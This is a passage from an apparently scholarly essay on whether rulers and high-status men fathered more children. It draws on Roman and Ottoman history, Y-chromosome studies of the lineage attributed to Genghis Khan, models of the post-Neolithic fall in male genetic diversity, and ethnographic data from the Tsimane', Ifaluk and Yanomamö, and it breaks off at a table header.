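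Scheidel also compares Rome with the American South, where estimates suggest that white men fathered between 4 and 8 per cent of slaves in the 1850s. He expects the Roman share to have been higher because Romans had none of the racial and religious objections that southerners professed. This is a reasonable guess, but even 8 per cent, spread over many owners and their sons, would give most of them few additional children, far fewer than an eastern king had.

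Overall, Scheidel places Rome between open polygyny and modern monogamy. In *A peculiar institution?* (2009), he agrees with Betzig that rich men's mating remained polygynous and changed slowly, but disagrees with her tendency to treat the rule of monogamous marriage as unimportant before industrialisation. The rule gave poor citizens a reasonable hope of marrying, because it stopped the rich from collecting wives. The rich could still have several partners without taking brides from their fellow citizens, because they could buy women from outside the community. This would reconcile equality among citizens with reproductive inequality, although that inequality remains unmeasured.

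### Powerful people who had few children

The Ottoman sultans followed rules that limited their own families, which conflicts with Betzig's premise that rulers used every form of power to reproduce. Their harems reportedly held between 200 and 1,200 women, yet for much of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries a concubine who had borne the sultan a son usually had no more children by him. In *The Imperial Harem* (1993), the historian Leslie Peirce attributes the practice to the politics of succession. Each prince needed a mother who would run his household and promote his claim to the throne, and she could not do this for two rivals. Süleyman the Magnificent caused a scandal when he had several sons with one concubine, Hürrem, and married her.

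The struggle between princes reduced the family further. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had his nineteen brothers strangled, leaving him as their father's only surviving son. In the following century the dynasty largely stopped killing princes and instead confined them to the palace, where they could not have children unless they became sultan. These practices reduced the number of a sultan's descendants but made winning the throne much more important to each of his sons.

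Other rulers had few children without any such policy. Trajan and Hadrian governed the Roman empire when it was near its largest, but neither is known to have had a child, and each left the empire to an adopted heir. Philip II of Spain, who ruled much of Europe and the Americas, badly wanted a son. *Queens and Wet Nurses* reports that he first married at sixteen, and that court doctors bled his wife's legs to make her fertile. She died of an infection in 1545 after giving birth. His second wife, Mary Tudor of England, was thirty-eight and had a false pregnancy. The son who succeeded him was not born until 1578, to his fourth wife. A hundred concubines would almost certainly have given him sons, but under Christian marriage law a concubine's son could not easily inherit.

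Some powerful people could not have children, or had promised not to. Medieval popes and bishops ruled territories and raised armies under a rule of celibacy, though a number of them broke it. Eunuchs rose to high office in Persia, Byzantium and China. Ancient historians report that the eunuch Bagoas poisoned Artaxerxes III and his successor, then put Darius III on the throne. Bagoas can't have sought power in order to have more children, but his ambition could still have come from an evolved drive for power, which does not require that aim, or from a wish for safety, wealth or revenge.

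### How monogamy came to bind rulers

Many societies have had mostly monogamous marriages because few men could afford a second wife. A rule that forbids even a king to take a second wife is much rarer. Scheidel finds the earliest evidence of such a rule in Greece and Rome. Homer's heroes keep several women, but by historical times Greeks regarded polygamy as a custom of barbarians and tyrants. In Athens, the laws of Solon in the early sixth century BCE excluded illegitimate children from the family, so an aristocrat could no longer enlarge his family with sons by concubines.

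One explanation for monogamy is that men agreed to limit competition among themselves. Richard Alexander and his colleagues argued in 1979 that a ban on multiple wives makes reproduction more equal among men, which reduces conflict and helps large societies hold together. Ordinary men have the most to gain from such a ban, and they can demand it when the elite needs them as soldiers. This fits the Greek and Roman city-states, which relied on citizen armies. It works less well as a general theory, because many polygynous tribes also needed every man to fight.

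According to Scheidel's chapter in Morris and Scheidel, noble harems in Persia had left poor men short of wives by about 500 CE. King Kavadh tried to break the nobles' hold on women, apparently exempting his own harem, and the nobles deposed him for a time. A reformer named Mazdak later gained a large following by preaching that anyone with surplus land, goods or women should share them. Khosrow I crushed the movement with great bloodshed. The sources are confused and mostly hostile to Mazdak, but they suggest that harems could be politically dangerous to the people who kept them.

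In *The Puzzle of Monogamous Marriage* (2012), Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the idea of group advantage to explain why monogamy had spread even as differences in wealth grew. They proposed that societies with monogamous marriage competed more successfully with others, so the norm spread through conquest, conversion and imitation, without anyone needing to have planned its benefits. In their account, monogamy leaves fewer men without wives, and unmarried men commit more crime. Married men who can't look for another wife put more effort into their children and savings. Weaker competition for young brides also narrows the age gap between husbands and wives.

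The first step in this chain is questionable, because Gaddy and colleagues' censuses show that polygynous regions often have no more unmarried young men than others. Scheidel discusses a comparison of 156 modern states in which the monogamous ones were richer, more populous and less corrupt. He doubts that this shows monogamy was the cause, because European powers exported their marriage law together with their schools, courts and industries. Among larger premodern states in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 46 per cent had imposed monogamy, compared with 11 per cent of bands and tribes. That difference fits the theory, but more than half of the larger states did not impose it. China, whose emperors kept thousands of women, was one of the most durable large states.

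A benefit to society doesn't explain why a king would obey the rule. In Europe, much of the explanation is the church, which took over monogamy from the Romans. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, called it a "Roman custom". Germanic kings continued to take several wives or concubines, and the church spent centuries trying to stop them and to restrict divorce. Its most effective method was controlling which children were legitimate. The rule therefore limited who could succeed a king long before it limited his sex life. Charles II of England, for example, acknowledged at least a dozen children by his mistresses but had none by his queen, and his brother inherited the throne.

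Much of the rest of the world outlawed polygamy quickly. Scheidel dates Japan's first laws against polygyny to 1880 and bans on polygamy to 1926 in Turkey, 1935 in Thailand and 1963 in Nepal. In parts of Africa between Senegal and Tanzania, 20 to 30 per cent of married men still have more than one wife. Formal rules also do not always restrain a ruler who answers to nobody. Scheidel repeats reports that Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il of North Korea kept a corps of young women, chosen for their looks, in about a hundred mansions.

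The years from 1880 to 1963 span about three generations. At the earlier illustration's rate of 0.015 standard deviations per generation, selection would have changed people's appetite for power by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation in that time. The men who governed these countries afterwards must have had much the same inherited dispositions as their polygynous grandfathers. Those dispositions, whatever they are, do not compel a powerful man to take many wives regardless of law, cost and public opinion. Yet politicians kept competing for office after it stopped bringing them harems, as we would expect if they wanted either power itself or its other rewards.

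## Genetic traces of prolific rulers and dominant male lines

Researchers can use DNA to test claims about royal families without relying on chronicles. If a ruler had hundreds of sons, and many of his sons and grandsons also had large families, an unusually large number of men living today should carry his Y chromosome. In 2003 geneticists reported that millions of Asian men may carry Genghis Khan's, and others made similar claims about ruling families in China and Ireland. Later studies have cast doubt on several of these links.

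### How geneticists identify and date a male line

A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, because most of it does not mix with any other chromosome. Occasionally a son's copy contains an error, or mutation, which his male-line descendants inherit. Men who share a set of these mutations belong to the same Y-chromosome lineage, and so share a male-line ancestor.

Geneticists use two kinds of mutation to trace male lines. The first is a change to a single letter of DNA. These changes are so rare at any given place that two men who share one almost certainly got it from the same ancestor, and they define the main branches of the male family tree, called haplogroups. The second is a change in the number of repeats in a microsatellite, a short piece of DNA repeated several times in a row. These changes happen much more often. A man's repeat counts at a dozen or so places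 form a profile, or haplotype, which geneticists can use to tell fairly recent branches of a family apart. Since the counts can go down as well as up, distantly related men sometimes end up with the same profile by coincidence.

Geneticists estimate the age of a lineage from the genetic differences among its members. Suppose the members differ from the most common profile, presumably the founder's, by an average total of 0.4 repeats over 15 microsatellites. At one widely used rate, 0.00069 mutations per microsatellite every 25 years, those differences would take about 970 years to accumulate. Wang and Li (2013), in *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes*, warn that the choice between this rate and a faster one can change a date almost threefold. The faster rate would make the same lineage about 350 years old, moving its founder from the eleventh century to the seventeenth.

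Even an accurate date only indicates when the carriers' most recent common ancestor in the male line lived, and he may not be the man who made the lineage widespread. Apart from any new mutations, a conqueror has the same Y chromosome as his brothers, his father's brothers and their sons, so the lineage can be older than he is and include many men who were not his descendants.

### The lineage attributed to Genghis Khan

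In *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003) compared the Y chromosomes of 2,123 Asian men at 32 or more markers. Most men had a unique profile, and men who shared a profile generally came from the same population. But one group of closely related profiles appeared in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. On a diagram of genetic differences, the group formed a star, with one common profile in the middle and rarer ones a step or two away. A lineage forms this pattern when it spreads too fast for many mutations to build up.

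About 8 per cent of men in the region carried the star cluster. If the sample was representative, that meant some 16 million men, or one in 200 worldwide. Zerjal and colleagues estimated that these men's common ancestor lived about 1,000 years ago (likely range 700 to 1,300), probably in Mongolia, where the cluster was most varied. To become so common in about 34 generations, the lineage had to increase its share of the male population by an average of 36 per cent a generation, or about 35,000-fold in total. The researchers calculated that the probability of such a common lineage having so little variation by chance was below 1 in 10²³⁷.

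The evidence linking the cluster to Genghis Khan himself was circumstantial. The cluster's range closely matched his empire at his death in 1227, except that it also included the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom consider themselves his male-line descendants. He and his close male relatives had many children, and his descendants ruled large parts of Asia for generations. Mongol armies also slaughtered conquered populations, which would have removed other male lines. Zerjal and colleagues called the result a form of social selection, in which sons inherit their fathers' position and, with it, the opportunity to have many sons.

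*The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* also considered whether many or most Mongols had carried the lineage, in which case an expansion of ordinary Mongols could have spread it. The paper judged this unlikely because Mongolian men today have very varied Y chromosomes, and an expansion of the whole people should have spread several lineages together. Popular versions such as Discover's *1 in 200 Men are Direct Descendants of Genghis Khan* left out these qualifications.

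### The search for other prolific rulers

Researchers attributed another common lineage to Giocangga, who died in 1582 and whose grandson founded the state that became China's Qing dynasty. Wang and Li report that about 3.3 per cent of the East Asian men sampled carried this lineage. In north-west Ireland, about one man in five probably descends from the Uí Néill, a powerful early medieval dynasty (Guyon, Guez and colleagues, 2024, *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*).

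Researchers usually attribute a lineage to a ruler because the lineage is common, its estimated date fits, and a family is known to have been powerful in the right area. But when the date could be wrong by several centuries, one can find a powerful family that fits in most regions. A DNA match with the remains of a securely identified ruler would be more convincing.

In a 2015 study, Patricia Balaresque, Mark Jobling and their colleagues searched systematically for such lineages. Scientific American's *Genghis Khan's Genetic Legacy Has Competition* reports that they compared 5,321 men from 127 Asian populations and identified 11 successful lineages, including those attributed to Genghis Khan and Giocangga. The oldest dated to about 2100 BC. Several of the founders lived when hierarchical, authoritarian societies were appearing in Asia, though Jobling warned that the dates had very large margins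 of error. He also explained that many men have lots of sons by chance, but a lineage becomes common only if the sons are also likely to have lots of sons.

A year later, Guillot, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *High Frequency Haplotypes are Expected Events, not Historical Figures*, tested whether the lineages were unusual. The earlier search had picked out 15 profiles that were each carried by more than 20 men, without statistically testing whether 15 was a surprising number. Guillot and colleagues simulated 5,321 Y chromosomes, each with eight microsatellites like the real data, in a population where sons did not inherit their fathers' reproductive success. In 27.2 per cent of a million runs, at least 15 profiles each had more than 20 carriers. The whole distribution of common and rare profiles in the real data also fell within the simulated range.

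A male line can grow large by chance. In every generation some men have no sons and their lines end, while others have three or four. These differences accumulate, so after many generations a few lines have many members and most have few or none, even if no family ever had an advantage. Someone who looks only at the largest lines will be tempted to attribute their size to the founders' power.

This removes the main support for the nine new founders, but it doesn't show that the lineages grew by chance. Guillot and colleagues set the simulation's overall diversity to best match the real data. Inherited success would have lowered the diversity in those data, so their model may already include some of its effect. They also tested only how common the profiles were. Zerjal and colleagues had asked whether a lineage could be both so common and so young, which is less likely to happen by chance.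 Zerjal and colleagues' result therefore depends much more on whether they got the age right.

### An older cluster and the tombs of the Golden Horde

Wei, Yan and colleagues (2018) re-examined the star cluster's age with far more data in *Whole-sequence analysis*. They studied long Y-chromosome sequences from 34 men in the cluster and its closest related lineage, and surveyed 18,210 people from 292 populations. They estimated that the cluster's common ancestor lived 2,576 years ago, with a range of 1,975 to 3,178. Even the most recent date in that range is more than a thousand years before Genghis Khan. The cluster's branching pattern fitted the spread of Mongolic-speaking peoples in general, and they traced the populations with the most carriers to an old Mongol clan or to ordinary Mongol tribes. They found no direct evidence of a link to Genghis Khan.

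The older date also makes the lineage's growth less extraordinary. A 35,000-fold increase over 2,576 years, or about 86 generations, requires growth of 13 per cent per generation instead of 36 per cent. Guyon and colleagues collected growth rates for successful male-line groups from studies that do not mention warfare between the groups, and the lowest was 12 per cent per generation. Few groups could sustain such growth for 86 generations, so the star cluster still needs some explanation. But its members could have had a modest advantage for a very long time, rather than one ruler's family having an enormous advantage for a few centuries.

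The distribution of the cluster among living peoples also suggests that it did not originate with Genghis Khan. *The medieval Mongolian roots of Y-chromosomal lineages from South Kazakhstan* (Zhabagin, Sabitov and colleagues, 2020) reports frequencies of 77 per cent among the Kerey, a Kazakh tribe, 38 per cent among the Hazaras and 35 per cent among Mongols. Kazakh tradition reserves descent from Genghis Khan for a separate noble class, the Töre, to which the Kerey don't belong. The Mongol Empire may still have helped spread the cluster, since some branches expanded in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when Mongols of many ranks were moving across Asia.

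Several other lineages are candidates for Genghis Khan's own. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* suggests he may have belonged to a haplogroup now common in western Eurasia, because men buried in elite Mongol graves carried it, but it also offers explanations in which these men were not his male-line relatives. *Y-chromosomal analysis of clan structure of Kalmyks* assigns a different lineage to rulers who may have descended from his brother. *Molecular genealogy of Tusi Lu's family reveals their paternal relationship with Jochi* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2019) identifies another candidate from a clan in north-western China that claims descent from Genghis Khan's sixth son. Family traditions are not enough to choose between these candidates, since many families had good reason to claim such an ancestor.

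The descendants of Jochi, Genghis Khan's eldest son, ruled the Golden Horde, the north-western part of the Mongol Empire. In *Genomes of the Golden Horde elites and their implications for the rulers*, Askapuli, Kanzawa-Kiriyama and colleagues (2026) analysed ancient DNA from three men and a woman from four mausoleums in Kazakhstan. All three men belonged to the star cluster and shared a recent male-line ancestor. Their genomes were closest to those of Mongolian and East Asian populations, and they had medieval relatives in Mongolia.

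Local tradition held that one of the men was Jochi and the woman his daughter. But Jochi died in 1227, and Hawks, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde* that the man identified as him lived after 1300 and that the woman was not that man's daughter. Another of the men lived in the 1700s, more than two centuries after the Golden Horde ended.

News coverage drew a much bigger conclusion, as in Live Science's *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed*. Smithsonian magazine's *Are 1 in 200 Men Alive Today Really Related to Genghis Khan* answered "Probably Not". Both articles relied on the real finding that the men in the tombs carried a branch of the star cluster that is rare today, while most living carriers belong to a larger branch. If the men were Genghis Khan's male-line descendants, he must have carried the rare branch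 too, and the millions of men in the larger one do not descend from him in the male line.

Nobody knows whether the three men were descendants of Genghis Khan. According to UW–Madison's statement on the study, *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*, the question of which branch he carried, if any, will remain open until someone finds his burial place. The three men were also paternal relatives, so they are evidence about one family rather than three independent samples of the elite. Askapuli and colleagues concluded that the star cluster had a confirmed association with the Mongol Empire, but this doesn't establish how many descendants Genghis Khan had.

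Even DNA from a securely identified male-line descendant of Jochi might not reveal Genghis Khan's Y chromosome. Razib Khan, in *Genghis Khan, the Golden Horde and an 842-year-old paternity test*, recounts that a rival tribe kidnapped Genghis Khan's wife and gave her to one of its men. She was heavily pregnant with Jochi when her husband's forces freed her about nine months later. If that man was Jochi's father, Jochi's male-line descendants carry his Y chromosome rather than Genghis Khan's.

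The headlines also confuse being related to Genghis Khan with descending from him through men only. Thirty generations back, a family tree has about a billion places for ancestors, with many people filling more than one, and only one place is on the all-male line. Millions of people could therefore descend from Genghis Khan through at least one woman, and their Y chromosomes would not show it.

### How male diversity can fall while most men have children

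A much older and more widespread pattern may also seem to support the idea that a few powerful men fathered most children. In 2015 Monika Karmin and her colleagues used Y chromosomes from living men to estimate how male genetic diversity had changed. They found a sharp fall in many parts of the world. In most places it happened about 3,000 to 5,000 years ago, although the dates vary with the region and the assumed mutation rate. Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, showed no such fall. At the most extreme point, the estimated effective population size was 17 times as large for women as for men.

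Effective population size is the size of an idealised population, in which everyone has the same chance of reproducing, that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. A 17-to-1 ratio of female to male effective size therefore does not mean that 17 women had children for every man who did, though people sometimes read it that way. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018) encourage this reading in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups explain the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome*, where they briefly define effective population size as the number of individuals who contribute offspring to the next generation.

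In a population with a constant number of men, *N*, each man has one surviving son on average. If reproductive success does not run in families, the male effective size is roughly *N*/*V*, where *V* is the variance in the number of surviving sons. When men differ only by luck, *V* is about 1, so the effective size is close to the actual number of men. For the effective size to be a seventeenth of the actual number, *V* must be 17. This would happen if one man in 18 had 18 surviving sons and the others had none, which is close to the popular picture of the distant past.

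Inherited success can produce a similar fall with far less inequality. Suppose that men in a growing clan raise 1.14 sons on average and men in a shrinking clan raise 0.86. People would hardly notice the difference within one generation, and most men in both clans could be fathers. After 20 generations, however, a growing clan that started with 50 men will have nearly 700, while a shrinking clan that started at the same size will have two or three. Whole male lines disappear without a few men ever monopolising the women.

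The ratio of 17 to 1 also makes the male decline look larger than it was. Guyon and colleagues estimated from Karmin's graphs that male effective population size fell by a factor of 2.4 in Siberia, 6.7 in Europe and 3.5 on average across regions. The ratio grew so large partly because the estimate for women kept rising.

Zeng and colleagues doubt that inequality within groups was the main cause of the decline in Y-chromosome diversity, and their argument from timing is strong. Diversity recovered in each part of the Old World when chiefdoms and states were forming. If powerful men's harems had caused the decline, diversity should have kept falling as societies grew more unequal and rulers controlled more women. The emperors with the largest recorded families mostly lived after diversity had reached its lowest point, and there were too few of them to keep it low across whole continents.

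### Killing between clans or unequal growth

Both leading explanations start with clans that trace descent through men. Sons stay in their father's clan and wives come from other clans, so the men of one clan have similar Y chromosomes while the women have varied mitochondrial DNA. If such a clan dies out, an entire male line can disappear with it. Zeng and colleagues propose that clans died out because they fought, and that the victors killed related men but often took in the women, so mitochondrial diversity survived.

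Zeng and colleagues simulated this with populations of 10,000 to 30,000 men. In one typical case, 100 groups of 100 men began with 500 male lineages. Each generation, fighting killed a share of the men, and smaller groups suffered more deaths. The survivors then had enough sons to restore the original male population, and when a group disappeared, the largest one split to replace it. After 60 generations, or about 1,500 years, many lineages had vanished and one or a few had become dominant. Few or none disappeared when they kept the killing the same but mixed the lineages evenly among the groups at the start, so that group membership was unrelated to male descent.

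Zeng and colleagues find support in ancient European burials. Among the Bell Beaker people, whose sites stretch from Iberia to Hungary, 81 per cent of the men sampled belonged to one haplogroup. Among earlier hunter-gatherers, men buried at a single site often came from male lines that had split thousands of years before. This is good evidence that related men stayed together and that their lines spread widely. It doesn't show how other lines ended, because clans that outgrew their neighbours without fighting would have left similar graves.

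Guyon and colleagues tested whether the killing was necessary, because archaeologists disagree about how violent the period was and Zeng's model assumes that at least 15 per cent of men died in fighting in every generation. They simulated 1,500 people in five villages, each with three clans, for 100 generations. They let some clans grow slightly faster than others and let clans split once they passed 150 people. Members divided at random in some versions, while in others they divided by ancestry, so that brothers and close cousins stayed together, as ethnographers have observed in several societies.

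The table gives the factor by which male effective size fell in five versions of the model. The first measure uses genetic differences between men in the same village. The second estimates past effective size from the DNA of men in all the villages at the end of the simulation, as Karmin's team did with real DNA.

| How clans split | Unequal growth | Killing between clans | Fall within villages | Fall by Karmin's method |
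|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | No | 1.3 | None |
| At random | No | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| By ancestry | No | Yes | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| By ancestry | Yes | No | 21.1 | 2.8 |
| By ancestry | Yes | Yes | 24.8 | 3.1 |

In simulations by Guyon and colleagues, unequal clan growth and splitting by ancestry were enough to greatly reduce men's effective population size without any killing. Adding violence made little difference in the long run. Splitting by ancestry matters because it keeps each male line in one clan. If clans divide at random, a line that dies out in one of them probably survives in another. When the simulated population grew for 100 generations before male-line clans appeared, women's effective size reached about 19 times men's, close to the ratio of 17 in the real data.

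The peaceful explanation also has weaknesses. Only about 14 per cent of known societies with male-line descent have clans that regularly split in this way, and nobody knows how common they were 5,000 years ago. The growth rates come from studies that don't mention warfare, but that doesn't show there was none. The low point in the basic model also comes only 30 generations ago, which is far too late. To move it back to around 3,000 years ago, Guyon and colleagues had to assume that clans later became less important or stopped growing so unequally. Zeng and colleagues make a similar assumption, that early states suppressed fighting between clans.

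Part of the fall may be an artefact. If men mostly stay where they were born and researchers sample only a few places, the standard method can show a drop in male diversity that never happened.

Ancient DNA may eventually separate the two explanations, because killing reduces male effective population size faster. After 20 generations, it had fallen by a factor of 3.3 in the violent version of the model with unequal growth and by only 1.4 in the peaceful one. Samples from one site over several centuries could therefore show which explanation fits better there, and the answer may well differ between regions.

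Guyon and colleagues also tested polygyny directly, with a model based on the Kipsigis of Kenya. Some Kipsigis men have up to 12 wives, and on average 83 per cent of women share a husband. Polygyny reduced male effective size about fourfold, which Guyon and colleagues consider too little to explain the worldwide pattern alone. Their conclusion is convincing for diversity within villages, where unequal clans produced a 21-fold fall. But by the method Karmin used, polygyny had a larger effect than unequal clans, so the simulations don't rule it out.

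Ancient cemeteries provide better evidence against the idea that a few men fathered most of a community's children by different women. If they had, half-siblings should be common, but they are rare among Neolithic and Bronze Age burials, most of them European. The one known exception is Hazleton North in England.

### Inherited position and inherited desires

A male line that grows for many generations suggests that sons inherited an advantage from their fathers, and written genealogies can show what it was. Among Chinese families of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, high-status imperial lineages grew faster and died out less often than low-status ones. Documents record these families' rank, so researchers don't have to infer it from how widely their Y chromosomes spread.

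Burials can also link rank to kinship. Max Planck Society's *New genomic study uncovers family ties linking Scythian elite burials* describes a 2026 study of 85 people from Iron Age Central Eurasia, 38 of them from elite graves. Members of the elite had relatives at other elite sites, which suggests that families passed down their status. Nearly half of the elite were women, whose role in passing on rank would not show up in Y-chromosome data.

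The spread of a lineage can't show whether the sons also inherited a desire for power. A khan's line would spread if his sons simply received herds, soldiers and wives by birthright, or if ambitious sons beat their brothers in every generation. The Y chromosomes of living men would look alike in both cases.

The Y chromosome is also unlikely to carry a desire as complicated as a taste for power, because it has few genes and most of them have specialised functions. If that taste is partly heritable, most of the genes involved are probably on other chromosomes, and a son receives only half of his father's DNA on those. After 34 generations, the expected share of a man's DNA on those chromosomes that came from the founder through the male line is one part in 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. Since a person's full set of DNA has only about six billion letters, a man could carry Genghis Khan's Y chromosome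 and have inherited nothing else from him through that line.

Zerjal and colleagues suggested that, in the simplest models, the star cluster's founder would have contributed about 4 per cent of the region's DNA on chromosomes other than the Y. That would be correct if he had fathered all the men in the cluster himself. But in a lineage that grew over dozens of generations, each new wife brought in DNA from outside, so the founder's share kept shrinking while his Y chromosome became more common.

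Genes that encouraged people to seek power could still have spread if they repeatedly helped their carriers have more children, but they would have passed through daughters as well as sons and soon separated from any one Y chromosome. To find them, researchers would need to identify genetic differences associated with a desire for power and show that selection made them more common, neither of which they can do by counting a conqueror's male-line descendants.

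## Status and number of children in societies studied directly

An anthropologist who lives in a village can count the children of every man in it, including men no chronicler would have mentioned. These counts are far better evidence than stories about kings for whether status brings men more children, because they include childless men as well as prolific ones. The men also live under the same marriage customs, and one person counts all their children in the same way.

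Village counts have weaknesses of their own. A village may have only fifty grown men, so a few unusual families can change the result. Men tend to gain both status and children as they get older, so an analysis that ignores age will link the two even where status has no effect. Most researchers also have to take people's word for who fathered whom.

### Thirty-three societies compared

A person's *status* is his relative access to contested resources within a group and the deference its other members show him. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 statistical associations between men's status and their reproduction from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine complicate the relationship between the two. The studies measured status by political influence, wealth, hunting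 skill or physical formidability, which includes height, strength and a man's record as a warrior.

The overall correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 per cent range of 0.09 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Differences in status were associated with under 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproduction (0.19 squared is 0.036). If both followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 men with above-average status would also have above-average reproductive success, compared with 44 of every 100 men with below-average status. The difference is real but too small to identify high-status men by how many children they have.

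The average may be slightly too low because von Rueden and Jaeggi entered a result as zero when an older paper reported only that it was not significant. The true value may have been small and positive. They found no sign that researchers had published mainly positive results. The average also combines very different outcomes, which the table separates. Positive numbers always mean that status helped a man reproduce.

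| Outcome | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Number of children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (wives, affairs, early marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer deaths among his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health, productivity or short gaps between births | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status was more strongly linked to the number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, and accounted for just under 9 per cent of the variation where polygyny occurred. High-status men had more surviving children mostly because they had more children, and only slightly because their children were more likely to survive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that the traits that gave men status helped them more in winning mates than as parents, though they add that many children die from causes no father can prevent. Under monogamy,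 a high-status man could not take a second wife, but he tended to marry a woman who was younger, healthier or more productive. Status was as strongly linked to births under monogamy as under polygyny. That comparison is rough because the figures for different outcomes came from different studies.

How people got their food made little difference to the estimated association between status and number of children. It was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for gardeners, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, though the herders' figure rests on only 15 associations. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, and found no evidence that it did. But the forager estimate has a range of 0.05 to 0.32, so the true value could be well below or well above the farmers' estimate.

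In the combined model, all four measures of status had almost exactly the same effect. Part of this agreement comes from the method, which averages many models and counts a factor's effect as zero in any model that omits it. The two best models, which carried about 90 per cent of the weight, omitted both the type of status and the way of living. The data therefore gave no good reason to separate the four measures, but did not show that they are equal. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that power in particular brought men children, since a skilled hunter who commanded nobody seems to have done about as well as a man with political influence.

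### The comparison with other primates

Von Rueden and Jaeggi ran the same kind of analysis on 53 results for males of other primate species and got 0.80, about four times the human figure of 0.19. Both figures are on the Fisher's Z scale, which stretches large correlations and leaves small ones almost unchanged. As an ordinary correlation, the human figure is still 0.19, but the primate figure is about 0.66, although the paper's abstract gives it as a correlation of 0.80. At 0.66, dominance rank is associated with about 44 per cent of the variation in reproductive success among males. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, 73 of every 100 high-ranking males would have above-average success.

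The primate figure also covers only mating success, from a single 1991 data set, whereas the human figure mixes five outcomes. A male that mates often may not father many surviving offspring, since a female may mate with several males and some of the young die. The fairest comparison is therefore with human mating success, which has figures of 0.20 in polygynous societies and 0.13 in monogamous ones, and this still leaves a large gap. To explain it, Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that men depend on each other for food, unite against bullies and guard their mates, and that women have more say in whom they mate with. Their analysis didn't test these explanations.

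### Fighters and leaders among the Tsimane'

A correlation doesn't show how status leads to children. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan, 2011) examined this among the Tsimane', who hunt and grow crops in the Bolivian Amazon. The study separated *dominance*, status based on the ability to impose costs on others, from *prestige*, which others grant freely to someone with skills or benefits to offer. It treated a man as dominant if he was likely to win a one-on-one fight and as prestigious if he had influence across the whole community.

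Both kinds of men had more children within marriage than others of their age, and both had more affairs. Allies supported them and competitors deferred to them, but neither kind received more food from other people. Only the prestigious men also lost fewer of their children, and only they married women who began having children earlier. In the statistical analysis, this earlier start was the strongest link between status and the number of surviving children. A wife who has her first child at 17 rather than 20 has three more years to have children, enough for at least one more birth.

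According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of the wider research programme, men gained prestige through leadership, skill in speaking, hunting, and newer abilities such as dealing with markets and managing in town. High-status men also had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and fewer respiratory illnesses. This leaves some doubt about cause, because good health could help a man win fights, earn respect and raise children, and these would then be correlated even if status itself had no effect. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that influence was associated with reproductive success in some Tsimane' villages but not in others, depending on their distance from the market town.

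Neither kind of status here amounts to despotism. A Tsimane' man who could beat his neighbours in a fight couldn't order them to work or kill them with impunity. His advantage supports the idea that being formidable helped men reproduce, but it is only indirect evidence about rulers. *Cooperation with high status individuals may increase one's own status*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes later research in an Amazonian community. It reports that people are typically averse to letting aggressive individuals gain high status and often give it to those who show the most value to others.

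### Salaries and chiefs on Ifaluk

The Ifaluk study shows how quickly a new kind of success can become associated with larger families. When Turke and Betzig visited in 1983, 446 people lived on the atoll's half square mile. Most households earned 10 to 30 dollars a month from dried coconut. After the Second World War, the American administration began paying a few men one to three dollars an hour to teach or give first aid. The men in the 13 full-time posts could buy imported food and take their families to hospital on another island.

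Turke and Betzig calculated the average number of children that men fathered in each five-year age range and added the averages together. This sum estimates a lifetime total without waiting for young men to grow old.

| Group of men | Estimated lifetime number of children |
|---|---|
| Present or past salary earners | 8.0 |
| Chiefs, their likely successors and their advisers | 5.6 |
| The chiefs alone | 3.3 |
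| Men with neither a salary nor chiefly rank | 4.1 |
| All men | 5.4 |

Men with full-time salaries became fathers at about 22, nearly three years earlier than other men, and the mothers of their first children were also about three years younger than other men's partners. All 13 of these salaried men had children. Almost all had been hired before, or just after, they started a family, so having children did not get them their jobs. Family connections may have helped them get hired. Four were sons or brothers of wealthy men, and two more were sons of high chiefs. Such men might have married early even without a salary.

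The chiefs are the obvious exception. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had made some of the seven infertile, since one had no children after more than forty years of marriage to three successive wives, and two others had only one child each. Without the men suspected of infertility, the chiefs' average rises to 6.0, above the figure for the whole island. But Turke and Betzig excluded apparently infertile men only from the chiefs, not from the population they compared them with. With only seven chiefs, the safest conclusion is that the study doesn't show whether being chief helped a man have more children. Even if it did, it would be little evidence about ambition, because the title normally passed to the eldest son of the chief's eldest sister.

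*Ethnic Culture as Related to Sexual and Reproductive Behavior in the Republic*, a study of ethnic groups in Suriname, reports that having many children improves a person's chances of election to local leadership among the Maroons. A researcher who counted only leaders and their children there would find a positive correlation and could easily conclude that leadership led to more children, rather than the reverse.

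### Yanomamö men who had killed

The best-known count of this kind comes from Chagnon's (1988) *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, which used records he had collected over 23 years among the Yanomamö, who live in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil. In the dozen villages he studied, about 30 per cent of deaths among men were violent. A man who had taken part in a killing went through a purification ritual and became known as *unokai*. There were 137 *unokai*, and they included 44 per cent of all men aged 25 or over. Most had taken part in one killing, and one man had taken part in 16.

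| Estimated age | Killers | Their average number of children | Other men | Their average number of children |
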